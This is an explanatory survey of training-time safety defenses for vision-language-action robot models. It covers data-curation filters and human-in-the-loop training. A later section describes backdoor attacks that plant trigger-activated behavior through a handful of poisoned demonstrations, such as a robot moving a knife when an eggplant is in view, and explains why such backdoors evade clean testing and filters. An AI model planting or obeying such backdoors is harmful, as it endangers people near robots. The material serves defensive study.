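# Training-time defenses for vision-language-action models

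## What a vision-language-action model is and what can go wrong

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that maps camera images and a plain-language instruction to a robot's movements. Engineers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, which can already describe pictures and answer questions about them, and training it further on demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions with an instruction attached, often produced by a person steering the robot by remote control. Robots have traditionally used separate modules for perception, planning and control. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a VLA model does all three in one network. As a result, engineers can't identify a part of the program that keeps the robot's arm away from a person's hand. Any caution the robot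 shows has to come from its training or from a separate component that checks its actions. Training-time defenses aim to make the model safer by changing how it learns before deployment.

### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly released model of the same name with 7 billion parameters. The model takes an instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two visual encoders divide the image into patches and turn each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. SigLIP captures the meaning of what is in view, DINOv2 captures finer spatial detail, and OpenVLA joins their outputs. A small network called the projector then converts the embeddings into the format that a language model uses for words.

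Patches and words enter the language backbone, Llama 2, as a single sequence. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports a history length of one, so the model receives only the current image and has no record of what happened earlier.

The output is an action of seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. A language model can only emit tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA divides each number's range in the training data, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, into 256 equal bins and reassigns the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary to those bins. The model emits seven tokens one after another, software turns them back into numbers, the arm moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

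Generating actions token by token is slow. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) measured about 0.24 seconds per action, or four actions a second, while two-armed robots need 25 to 50 or more. Their variant, OpenVLA-OFT, replaces the tokens with a small network on top of the backbone that computes the numbers directly by regression. It computes actions for eight time steps at once, a group called an action chunk. Each chunk takes about 0.07 seconds, or roughly 110 actions a second.

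π0 (pi-zero), from the company Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching instead. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, start from a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters, PaliGemma, and add an "action expert" of 300 million. During training, they take a real chunk of 50 actions, $A$, and random noise, $\epsilon$, and mix them:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

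The network learns to output the direction from the noise to the action, $A - \epsilon$, given the images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. (Black and colleagues print this direction with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with their rule for generating actions.) On the robot, the process starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps along the learned direction. An advantage over regression is that different noise can lead to different actions in the same situation. If half the demonstrators pass a cup on the left and half on the right, regression may settle on a path between the two, which would hit the cup. However, Kim and colleagues measured nearly equal success rates on benchmark tasks, 95.3% with regression and 95.4% with diffusion, a close relative of flow matching.

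Chunks create a safety risk because the robot does not use new camera images while it carries one out. In experiments on a real two-armed robot, Kim and colleagues executed 25 actions at 25 per second before querying the model again, so the robot moved for a full second based on an old image. If somebody reaches into the workspace during that second, the model cannot react.

### How the model learns

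Most VLA models learn by behavior cloning, that is, by reproducing the actions in their demonstrations. Li and colleagues define the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as an average over the demonstrations:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\big(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,1},\dots,o_{i,t},\, l_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is their number. Demonstration $i$ has $T_i$ time steps and the instruction $l_i$. At step $t$, the demonstrator took action $a_{i,t}$ after the observations $o_{i,1}$ to $o_{i,t}$. The term $\pi_\theta(\dots)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to that action. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the demonstrator's actions. OpenVLA applies this loss to its action tokens. OpenVLA-OFT instead uses the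 average absolute difference between predicted and recorded actions, and π0 uses a squared error on the flow direction. In every version, the target is the recorded action, and no term in the loss measures the action's effect on the world.

A vision-language-action model is trained in stages. The visual encoder and language backbone first learn from images and text collected from the web. The model then trains on robot data. For OpenVLA, this stage used 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of datasets from many laboratories, and made 27 passes over them in two weeks on 64 GPUs. Users then fine-tune the model for a particular robot on a much smaller dataset. *OpenVLA* used 10 to 150 demonstrations per task in its real-robot tests. π0 follows the same pattern, with more than 10,000 hours of robot data first and then between 5 and 100 or more hours of curated data for each later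 task.

Few users have the computing power to update 7 billion weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each existing weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction to it, $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 32, LoRA learns about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *OpenVLA*'s tests, LoRA trained 1.4% of the parameters and reached 68.2% success, against 69.7% for full fine-tuning. Each success rate comes from 33 attempts and has a standard error of about seven points, so the tests could have missed a moderate loss in performance.

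Freezing the visual encoder and training everything else gave a success rate of only 47.0%, a gap unlikely to come from the small samples alone. Li and colleagues describe the encoder as usually frozen or lightly tuned, but freezing it works poorly for OpenVLA. People who adapt the model to a new robot will therefore probably change its encoder, along with any protection that earlier training put there.

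### The models and the benchmark behind most of the evidence

OpenVLA is the main target in most published attack and defense studies on VLA models, according to Li and colleagues, because anyone can download it. It is no longer typical of VLA models. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), a description of an open robot system, reports that most current models use backbones of 2 to 4 billion parameters, often with diffusion or flow matching to generate actions. A defense that works on OpenVLA's action tokens may need to be rebuilt for those models.

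VLA models are usually tested on LIBERO, a simulated tabletop with one robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) designed it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and supplied 50 human demonstrations for each task. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, which is part of a larger suite of 100 tasks. *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) still reports results on all four. The success rates below, in percent, come from the comparison by Kim and colleagues.

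| Suite | What its tasks vary | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the target bowl stands | 84.7 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| Object | Which object the robot must move | 88.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects | 79.2 | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| Long | Longer tasks with mixed demands | 53.7 | 85.2 | 94.5 |
| Average | | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.1 |

The columns are not fully comparable because OpenVLA received one camera image, while OpenVLA-OFT also received a wrist camera view and the robot's state. With only the single image, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 95.3%.

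The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task, and the failure rate is the share in which it does not. Clean performance is the success rate with no attacker or disturbance, and it is the baseline for measuring how much a defense reduces normal performance. Kim and colleagues ran 500 attempts per suite. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of 95% has a standard error of about one point. A difference of a point or two between a defended and an undefended model is therefore weak evidence that the defense changed performance.

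A larger limitation is that LIBERO judges success only by whether the final arrangement meets a list of conditions, for example that the soup is in the basket. An arm that knocks over a bottle on the way scores the same as one that does not. Li and colleagues also relay a criticism that the test scenes differ so little from the training scenes that scores above 90% may reflect memorization. This criticism led to a later variant, LIBERO-PRO. A defense that leaves the LIBERO score intact has therefore preserved task completion in familiar scenes, but its effect on safety must be measured separately.

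### Three sources of harm

An attacker can alter the images that reach the model. The best-studied example is a printed adversarial patch within the camera's view, and Li and colleagues cite experiments in which patches cut task success by up to 100%. Behavior cloning offers no protection because its loss is an average over the demonstrations, so it rewards good outputs only on the images in $\mathcal{D}$. An image with an optimized patch is far from anything the demonstrators recorded. Training therefore doesn't constrain the model's output on that image, and the attacker searches for patches that produce bad outputs.

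An attacker can also tamper with the training data. Open X-Embodiment pools more than 70 separate datasets, and a company that fine-tunes models as a service accepts whatever demonstrations its customers send. Li and colleagues warn that a small share of poisoned recordings can plant a backdoor, behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, while performance without the trigger stays high. Imitation training helps the attacker because the poisoned recordings are part of $\mathcal{D}$, and a model that minimizes its loss on them learns the backdoor. LoRA does not prevent this, since even its small correction has enough capacity to encode the backdoor.

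Harm that occurs without an attacker is harder to delimit. On the two-armed robot, Kim and colleagues saw another model, RDT-1B, miss the bowl it was supposed to move and then pour ingredients into the empty space where the bowl should have been. They also found that their own model tended to rely on accidental visual cues and disregard the instruction. Without an added mechanism that feeds the instruction into the visual encoder, it approached the correct object 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three. Li and colleagues report that in test scenes composed automatically by a tool called VLATest, average success rates for seven VLA models ranged from 12.4% to 0.5% on four tasks of rising difficulty. Most such failures probably break nothing, but the arm is still moving in ways nobody intended.

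The behavior cloning loss contributes to this in two ways. It ignores the consequences of errors, so it penalizes a one-centimeter error equally over an empty table and next to someone's fingers. Small errors also carry the robot into situations that no demonstrator entered, where the next error is likely to be larger. Black and colleagues argue that high-quality demonstrations alone do not teach recovery because they contain hardly any mistakes to recover from. They therefore train first on diverse, lower-quality data and then on high-quality data. They offer this as an intuition and do not test it in isolation, but if it is right, keeping only flawless demonstrations may not make a robot safe.

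### What a defense can change, and when

Whoever controls training can change the data, the loss or the weights. They can remove, reweight or add demonstrations. They can change the loss, for example by adding a penalty for unsafe events such as collisions. They can also work directly on the weights, for example by repairing a model that has already learned something bad or by retraining one part of a model.

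A runtime safety filter leaves the model as it is and checks each action before the motors receive it. In the version that Li and colleagues describe for AEGIS, one such filter, the model proposes an action $u$, and the filter substitutes the closest action within a set $\Omega_{safe}$ that its designers consider safe:

$$a_{safe} = \arg\min_{a\,\in\,\Omega_{safe}} \lVert a - u \rVert^2$$

A safety filter can rule out an action altogether, whereas training can only make it less probable. But the filter is only as good as its safe set, and geometry describes "do not hit the table" much better than "do not put metal in the microwave". Filters also add delay at every step. A strict filter blocks useful actions and can push the robot into positions that were absent from the model's training data, which lowers the success rate. A training-time defense need not add any delay on the robot, and it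 can in principle cover hazards that nobody knows how to describe geometrically. However, the evidence that it works comes from tests, which reveal little about situations they don't cover.

Li and colleagues sort attacks and defenses by whether they occur during training or during operation. They list seven training-time attacks, all of which poison the model, and ten training-time defenses, which mostly address harm that can occur without an attacker. SafeVLA and SORL build safety into reinforcement learning, APO and Hi-ORS learn from human corrections, EvoVLA rewards genuine progress through the stages of a task, and Safe-Night VLA adds thermal and depth cameras. The survey presents none of the ten as a tested defense against adversarial patches or poisoned demonstrations. VLA-Forget comes closest because it removes unwanted behavior from a trained model, and a backdoor is one kind of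 unwanted behavior. Li and colleagues suggest that better-structured supervision would make backdoors harder to plant, but they don't measure this effect.

The table omits the defense in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025), which retrains OpenVLA's visual encoder specifically to withstand patches.

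## Choosing which demonstrations to train on

The earliest place to intervene is the training set. More data does not always help. OpenVLA's developers sharply reduced the weight of DROID, a collection of 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions, because it made the model worse. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that engineers should judge demonstrations one by one.

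A filter computes a score $q(\tau)$ for each demonstration $\tau$ and keeps those above a threshold $\kappa$:

$$\mathcal{D}_\kappa = \{\tau \in \mathcal{D} : q(\tau) > \kappa\}$$

Engineers then retrain the model on $\mathcal{D}_\kappa$ with the same loss. Behavior cloning still copies every remaining action, so the effect on safety depends on what $q$ measures. A fair test needs a control in which researchers delete the same amount of data at random, because a smaller dataset changes the result by itself.

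### How three filters compute their scores

DemInf, the filter that Hejna and colleagues built, measures how much a demonstration contributes to the mutual information between states $S$ and actions $A$ in the dataset:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

Entropy, $H$, measures how unpredictable something is. Mutual information is high when the dataset contains many different actions but the state largely determines which one comes next. A policy can fit such data easily. Mutual information includes the entropy of the actions because a robot that always did the same thing would be perfectly predictable but useless.

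DemInf first compresses states and short action sequences into a few numbers each, using networks called variational autoencoders. For each state-action pair $i$, it finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest other pair. It then counts how many states, $n_{s,i}$, and how many actions, $n_{a,i}$, lie within that distance. The pair's contribution is

$$\hat{I}_i = c - \psi(n_{s,i}+1) - \psi(n_{a,i}+1)$$

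where $c$ is a constant and $\psi$, the digamma function, grows roughly like a logarithm. If operators did similar things in similar states, the nearest pairs are close, the counts stay small and the contribution is high. If they did different things in the same state, the search must reach further and takes in many more states. The demonstration's score is the average over its steps. Hejna and colleagues do not delete single steps, because the moment when the gripper closes is hard to predict even in expert recordings, and a step-level filter might cut it out.

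On RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark with 300 demonstrations per task from operators of mixed skill, filtering with DemInf improved on training with all the data by more than 10% in a task that involves moving a can. In a harder task, placing a nut on a peg, DemInf was the only filter tested that helped. In experiments on a real Franka arm, half of the demonstrations were deliberately bad, and DemInf removed half of the dataset. The resulting policies beat those trained on a random half in both tasks, but training on everything worked slightly better for putting a pen in a cup. With only 15 trials per policy, that last difference could be chance.

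Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, delete parts of demonstrations instead of whole ones. They train a classifier to look at two images from a recording and estimate how many seconds of normal progress separate them. For a segment that lasted $T$ seconds and shows $T_p$ seconds of progress, the score is

$$V = T - T_p$$

A segment scores 1 if the robot took two seconds over something that normally takes one, and higher scores are worse. SCIZOR spreads segment scores over the individual steps, mixes in the average for the whole demonstration, and removes steps whose final score is above 0.58. To reduce repetition, another module groups segments with similar video and actions, and removes those whose similarity to another segment in the group exceeds 0.99, where 1 means identical.

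| Dataset | Share removed | Success after filtering | Gain over all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic (simulated) | 29.6% | 62.3% | 5.4 points |
| Open X-Embodiment mixture (tested in simulation) | 15.8% | 28.1% | 8.1 points |
| Sirius-Fleet (real robot) | 7.9% | 79.6% | 32.9 points |

Deleting the same shares of data at random gave success rates 16.1 points lower on average than SCIZOR. However, Zhang and colleagues chose both of SCIZOR's thresholds based on success rates on RoboMimic and the Open X-Embodiment mixture, so the gains on those two are probably overstated. They did not tune on Sirius-Fleet, where the gain was largest. Its 1,500 recordings mix a robot's own attempts with human interventions, so one recording contains both good and bad steps. SCIZOR beat DemInf by 19.2 points there, but did not beat it on RoboMimic, where quality differs mainly between operators.

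DemInf and SCIZOR never look at what the trained robot does. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, start from that. They train a policy, let it attempt the task 25 to 100 times, and record a return $R(\tau)$ of $+1$ for success and $-1$ for failure. They then estimate the influence of each demonstration $\xi$ on the expected return:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} \Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

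$$\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top} M^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in an attempt, $\ell$ is the training loss on one demonstrated step, and $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. $\Psi_a$ estimates how much the probability of the action $a'$ that the robot took in state $s'$ would rise if the demonstrated step $(s,a)$ had more weight in training. A demonstration therefore ranks high if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and low if it made those in failed attempts more likely.

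Agia and colleagues showed why this can matter in a test on a real robot. They recorded demonstrations of two ways to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, sliding it or picking it up, with twice as many demonstrations of sliding. They then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. After filtering the demonstrations with CUPID, the success rate was 84% to 88%. DemInf kept the sliding demonstrations because they varied less, and the policy kept sliding the bin.

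Researchers still have to work out how much to delete by trial and error. On the nut-and-peg task, Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration hurt performance, although Hejna and colleagues had improved a simpler policy by filtering demonstrations for the same task. Most of these tests used small single-task policies. The best evidence for VLA models comes from Agia and colleagues, who fine-tuned π0 on data selected with CUPID for a small policy. π0 also improved, which suggests that large-scale pretraining had not made it robust to bad demonstrations.

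### Does a better dataset make a safer robot?

None of these scores includes a term for harm. *TUCO* (2026), whose overview of curation research covers work up to this year, describes quality criteria such as task progress, smoothness of motion and usefulness to the policy. A dangerous demonstration can meet all of these criteria.

Suppose two operators each record a mobile robot carrying a cup down a corridor where someone is standing. One drives the robot straight past the person at 0.7 meters. The other slows down and steers around the person at 1.5 meters. Both deliver the cup, the second a few seconds later. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq (2026) labeled indoor navigation recordings by distance. Under those labels, the direct pass is "potentially unsafe" (0.6 to 1.2 meters) and the detour is safe.

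The filters would rank them differently. On the direct run, every two-second segment shows at least two seconds of normal progress, so SCIZOR gives it a score of zero or less and keeps it. Where the careful operator slows to half speed, the same calculation gives 1, which counts against the recording. If most operators drive straight, DemInf also finds the direct run easier to predict. CUPID gives credit to any demonstration that makes successful attempts more likely, and a robot that copies the direct run does deliver the cup. So the close pass survives all three filters, and two of them may throw away the careful alternative. (Deliberately poisoned recordings can look just as smooth and successful, and none of the three filters was designed to catch them.)

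Selecting demonstrations by task success alone can keep many unsafe ones. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,000 attempts by π0.5, the successor to π0, in simulated scenes with objects that the robot should avoid, such as a wine bottle. The robot received only its task instruction. It completed the task 1,324 times, and 88.6% of all attempts included at least one safety violation. Even if all of the roughly 570 attempts without a violation succeeded, at least 754 of the successes, or 57%, included one, and a filter that selects for success would keep them all. The researchers chose scenes where collisions were likely, so the share of successes with violations is probably much lower in ordinary data.

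Quality filters remove some dangerous data when the danger also spoils the task. Zhang and colleagues found that some segments flagged by SCIZOR showed the arm stuck against an obstacle. But the three largest categories of flagged segments were slow motion, failed manipulation and pauses, and a robot that is cautious around people also moves slowly and pauses. Hejna and colleagues likewise recommend removing pauses before running DemInf, which would otherwise favor them because they are highly predictable. These choices make sense for task success, but they also remove the recordings from which a robot could learn to wait until somebody has moved a hand out of the way.

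### Filters that score danger directly

A few projects from 2026 consider danger when selecting demonstrations. *OopsieVerse* (2026) is a simulator that tracks the "health" of each object. One of its filters removes every episode in which any object's health falls below 95. The researchers trained policies on filtered and unfiltered data and compared ordinary success with success without damage, a comparison missing from the work on quality filters. They conclude that filtering by health leads to safer imitation learning. But health falls only when something is damaged, so this filter would also keep the demonstration in which the robot passes a person at 0.7 meters.

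To catch a near miss, a filter needs to measure how close a demonstration came to harm. *FeaXDrive2* (2026), a project on automated driving, uses a time-to-collision check, which a near miss fails. A demonstration for a high-risk scene must pass this check, avoid contact, stay on drivable ground and keep at least 50% of the progress that the existing driving model makes. Without the progress requirement, the safest demonstration would be a car that doesn't move. These conditions rejected the demonstrations for only 25 candidate scenes, while 82,678 scenes stayed in the dataset, so the safety check removed very little data in this case.

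An equivalent rule for a robot arm would need the distance to people and fragile objects at every step, which somebody would have to measure or estimate from the images. Alternatively, engineers could use CUPID, whose formula works for any return, and set $R = -1$ for an attempt that succeeds dangerously. The ranking would then favor demonstrations that lead to safe success. Agia and colleagues used only task outcomes, so this remains untested.

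Deleting every demonstration that comes near an obstacle would be a mistake, because the model would then have no example of how to behave there. *ESCAPE* (2026) concentrates its demonstrations close to obstacles and keeps only those free of collisions. After a first round of training, it runs the policy in simulation and collects the states in which the robot is about to collide. It then uses a motion planner to generate a correction from a slightly earlier position and adds that correction to the training data. A safety filter should therefore check how the robot behaves near a hazard, not just how close it gets.

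### Does deleting failures delete recoveries?

Black and colleagues argued that flawless demonstrations cannot teach a robot to recover from mistakes. Filtering out whole demonstrations makes this problem worse. DemInf assumes that every recording ends in success, so a recording in which the operator drops an object must also show the operator picking it up again. Hejna and colleagues included such drops in their deliberately bad demonstrations. In one of their two Franka tasks, loading a dish rack, DemInf separated good demonstrations from bad ones exactly as the human labels did. Filtering out the bad demonstrations more accurately therefore removes more examples of recovery.

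Zhang and colleagues designed SCIZOR to avoid the problem by cutting out a failed grasp and keeping the successful second try. They don't measure how often it manages this, and one of their formulas gives reason for doubt. A step's score includes a discounted sum of the scores of earlier steps:

$$V_i = \sum_{t=0}^{i} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \hat{V}_t$$

Here $\hat{V}_t$ is step $t$'s own score and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. As printed, the formula carries the penalty for a mistake forward onto the recovery steps that follow it. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues describe the penalty as moving backward onto the steps that led to the mistake, which would make more sense. Anyone using the method should check which version the code implements.

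Another response is to select demonstrations in which the robot recovers from a mistake. *PGDG* (2026) starts from a single two-armed demonstration, generates variations in simulation, keeps successful ones that pass through informative recovery situations, and then removes near-duplicates. A recording that contains a mistake can be among the most valuable in the dataset if the robot recovers and the model does not also learn to make the mistake.

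*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) keeps unsafe examples but changes what the model learns from them by replacing the recorded action with "no action". Its training set combines 6,000 safe demonstrations with 6,000 generated unsafe samples.

### Filtering while the robot practices

Hi-ORS applies the same idea to data that the robot produces during training. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, let π0 attempt a task on a real robot while a person watches. The person can take over at any point, correct the robot and hand back control. At the end, a person marks the episode as a success or a failure. The training loss is π0's usual one with a switch in front:

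$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{R(\tau) \ge m\}\ \lVert v_\theta - (A - \epsilon)\rVert^2\right]$$

The squared term is π0's flow-matching error, where $v_\theta$ is the network's output. The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the episode's reward $R(\tau)$ reaches the threshold $m$ and 0 otherwise, so failed episodes contribute nothing to the loss, including those in which the human's correction didn't work. Some other methods treat an intervention as a preference for the human's action over the robot's, whereas Hi-ORS trains the policy to copy the actions in successful episodes.

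Across three tasks, Hi-ORS averaged 23.3 points above behavior cloning. On the hardest one, inserting a thin moisturizer package into its base, it reached 80% after 1.5 hours of training. Without human corrections it reached 0%, because the robot hardly ever produced a success to learn from. Lu and colleagues ran ten trials per measurement, so the 80% has a standard error of about 13 points. Smaller differences in their tests could be due to chance, but the drop to zero is too large for that. The trained robot also learned to lift the package and try again after a bad insertion. Its success rate rose when it had more tries, while the behavior cloning policy gained little from them.

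The reward is again the weak point for safety because it records only whether the task succeeded, so a collision on the way to success goes into the training data. The reward also keeps or discards each episode as a whole. If the robot swings toward a person, the operator corrects it and the task then succeeds, the model is trained to copy the swing as well as the correction. Hi-ORS reduces this effect somewhat by recording human-controlled periods at a higher rate. The person who marks episodes could also reject dangerous successes, which would make Hi-ORS a crude safety filter with almost no extra work.

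Lu and colleagues also delete steps in which the robot barely moves. When they left those steps in, the success rate fell to 20%. A team that added the "no action" examples from *ROBOSHACKLES* and then applied this filter would delete those examples.

### Adding demonstrations instead of removing them

A robot succeeds less often when a runtime safety filter pushes it into positions that its demonstrations never covered. Deleting demonstrations cannot solve this problem. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) address it in *Intervention-Robust VLA* by recording more ways of doing the same task.

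They give a short argument for why this should help. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in the new ones, and $p_{\mathbb{S}}$ the distribution that the robot encounters with the filter running. If a share $\beta$ of the data is new, the training distribution becomes

$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,p_0 + \beta\,p_\nu$$

The distance from this mixture to $p_{\mathbb{S}}$ is at most the weighted average of the two separate distances. So if the new demonstrations are closer to $p_{\mathbb{S}}$ than the ordinary ones, adding any amount of them brings the training data closer to $p_{\mathbb{S}}$. This argument concerns coverage and doesn't guarantee success. Nobody can check in advance whether the new demonstrations are closer, because $p_{\mathbb{S}}$ depends on the model, the filter and the scene.

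In the experiments, a Franka arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. Each model was trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more that differed by condition. "Diverse" demonstrations took curved or sideways routes with no obstacle in the way. "Avoidance" demonstrations went over, left or right of a blocking obstacle. The table shows the percentage of 20 attempts that succeeded without a collision for π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5.

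| Further demonstrations | Runtime filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Diverse | Yes | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Avoidance | Yes | 75 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

In the first row, models trained on the ordinary demonstrations hit the obstacle in every attempt. Those demonstrations were all free of collisions, but the visible obstacles were never in the way, so none of the demonstrations showed how to avoid one. Even a perfect safety filter would not have helped, because the training data contained nothing unsafe to remove.

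The second row shows how much the runtime filter lowers task success when the data doesn't match it. The filter prevented every collision, but π0.5's success rate at closing the drawer, including unsafe successes, fell from 45% to 5%. Training on varied demonstrations raised it above the original 45%. Each condition used the same total number of demonstrations, so the gain comes from variety. With only 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, the two varied sets still gave π0.5 success rates of 60% and 50% on the sponge task, compared with 5% for ordinary demonstrations.

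Huang and colleagues also switched the runtime filter off for π0.5 on the sponge task. The model trained on diverse demonstrations then avoided collisions in 80% of attempts and the one trained on avoidance in 65%, while the one trained on ordinary data never did. With unfamiliar obstacles, the first two figures fell to 50% and 35%. Oddly, the diverse demonstrations, which had no blocking obstacle, worked at least as well as demonstrations of avoidance. With 20 attempts each, the difference may be chance, or a robot that has learned curved routes may sometimes miss the obstacle by luck. Even the better model hit unfamiliar obstacles in half its attempts, which is far too often for a robot that works near people, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the data cannot replace the runtime filter.

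Their result also conflicts with DemInf's logic. Several routes past the same point make the next action harder to predict from the state, which raises $H(A \mid S)$ and lowers the score. In the recycling-bin test, DemInf favored the uniform strategy over the more varied one that worked. A team that collected diverse demonstrations and then filtered them for predictability could easily delete the ones that help the robot cope with its safety filter.

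## Poisoned demonstrations and repairing a model trained on them

Demonstrations that competently perform the wrong task can pass quality filters such as DemInf and SCIZOR and plant a backdoor in the model. The trigger may be an ordinary object on the table. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting and removing backdoors, tests three published attacks: BadVLA makes the robot fail at its task, GoBA makes it pursue a goal the attacker chose, and DropVLA makes the gripper open. In one GoBA test on a real arm, the robot was told to put a carrot in a pot. With an eggplant in view as the trigger, it instead picked up a knife and moved it toward the middle of the workspace.

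### Why a backdoored robot passes its tests

If a share $\rho$ of the demonstrations is poisoned, the behavior cloning loss splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \rho\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

The clean and poisoned demonstrations rarely conflict, because only the poisoned inputs contain the trigger. A network with billions of weights can learn both behaviors. Tests of clean performance never include the trigger, so they measure only how well the model learned the clean behavior.

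Testers could put random objects on the table and watch for odd behavior, but they would have to guess the right one. The trigger may not even be visible. Li and colleagues describe a backdoor that responds to the starting position of the robot's joints.

### Five demonstrations out of 500

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, replaced five of the 500 demonstrations in LIBERO-Spatial with poisoned ones and trained OpenVLA-OFT on the modified dataset. With the trigger present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of 500 attempts, even though the instruction still described the original task. Without the trigger, it completed the original task in 95.2% of attempts. The published figure for a clean model is 97.6%, but the test protocols may differ. Someone who downloads a poisoned model usually has no clean version to compare it with. Across four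 models and all four LIBERO suites, the attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average.

The attacker in this experiment controls the whole training process as well as the five poisoned demonstrations, so a dishonest fine-tuning service or model publisher could achieve the 86.4% result. Someone who can only add five demonstrations to a shared dataset has less power. With the same number of poisoned demonstrations, the model trained with GoBA, which trains normally on the mixed data, completed the attacker's task in only 7.6% of attempts.

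That low figure understates the threat. With the trigger present, the GoBA model failed at its instructed task in 93.6% of attempts, compared with 5.6% for a clean model. Five recordings were therefore enough to make the robot unreliable when the trigger appeared, even without special training. The GoBA model's success rate without the trigger was also lower, at 86.2%, which a careful buyer might notice.

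Huang and colleagues also attacked a real robot arm running π0.5, using 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 attempts. Without the trigger, it completed the instructed task in 48 of 80 attempts, compared with 50 for a clean model.

Huang and colleagues report no test with a single poisoned demonstration. They found that earlier attacks reached the attacker's goal more often as the share of poison rose, so one recording probably does less than five. But it isn't safe to assume that one remaining recording is harmless. In their main result, the backdoor spread to tasks with no poisoned example, which suggests that a single recording could also have wide effects. The five poisoned recordings came from five of the ten tasks in the suite, and the 500 test attempts covered all ten equally.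 Even if the attack had always worked on the five poisoned tasks, it must have worked at least 73% of the time on the other five to reach 86.4% overall.

### What a filter would have to catch

Suppose, for illustration, that a filter catches 80% of poisoned demonstrations and rejects 5% of clean ones. In this dataset, it would miss one of the five poisoned demonstrations and discard about 25 of the 495 clean ones.

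A filter that catches 80% of poisoned recordings misses one in five on average. If it catches each recording independently, the chance that it catches all five is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. To catch all five with 95% probability, it would need to detect each one about 99% of the time. In practice, recordings from the same attacker probably resemble each other, so a filter would catch all of them or miss all of them more often than if each detection were independent.

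A person could watch the 29 rejected recordings in about an hour, and about one in seven would be poisoned. After finding one, the reviewer could search the remaining data for similar recordings. This wouldn't be practical for pretraining, because rejecting 5% of OpenVLA's 970,000 demonstrations would leave 48,500 to watch.

The 80% and 5% are invented because there are no measured values. Huang and colleagues and *TMT* both test defenses, but neither screens demonstrations for poison before training. The survey by Li and colleagues lists no such filter among its training-time defenses. Such filters do exist for other neural networks. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) mentions methods that look for unusual features, gradients or clusters in the training data, but its own defense erases triggers from the camera image while the robot is running.

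Having a person or a vision-language model compare each robot demonstration's instruction with its recording seems worth testing as a check for poisoned data. In the attack by Huang and colleagues, the instruction describes one task and the recording shows another. This check would not cover every attack in the survey, because some leave the recorded actions unchanged.

### Does ordinary fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

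Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean demonstrations won't necessarily remove a backdoor. The clean data contains no trigger, so the loss doesn't directly penalize the model's response to one. Fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of what the model learns from the clean data.

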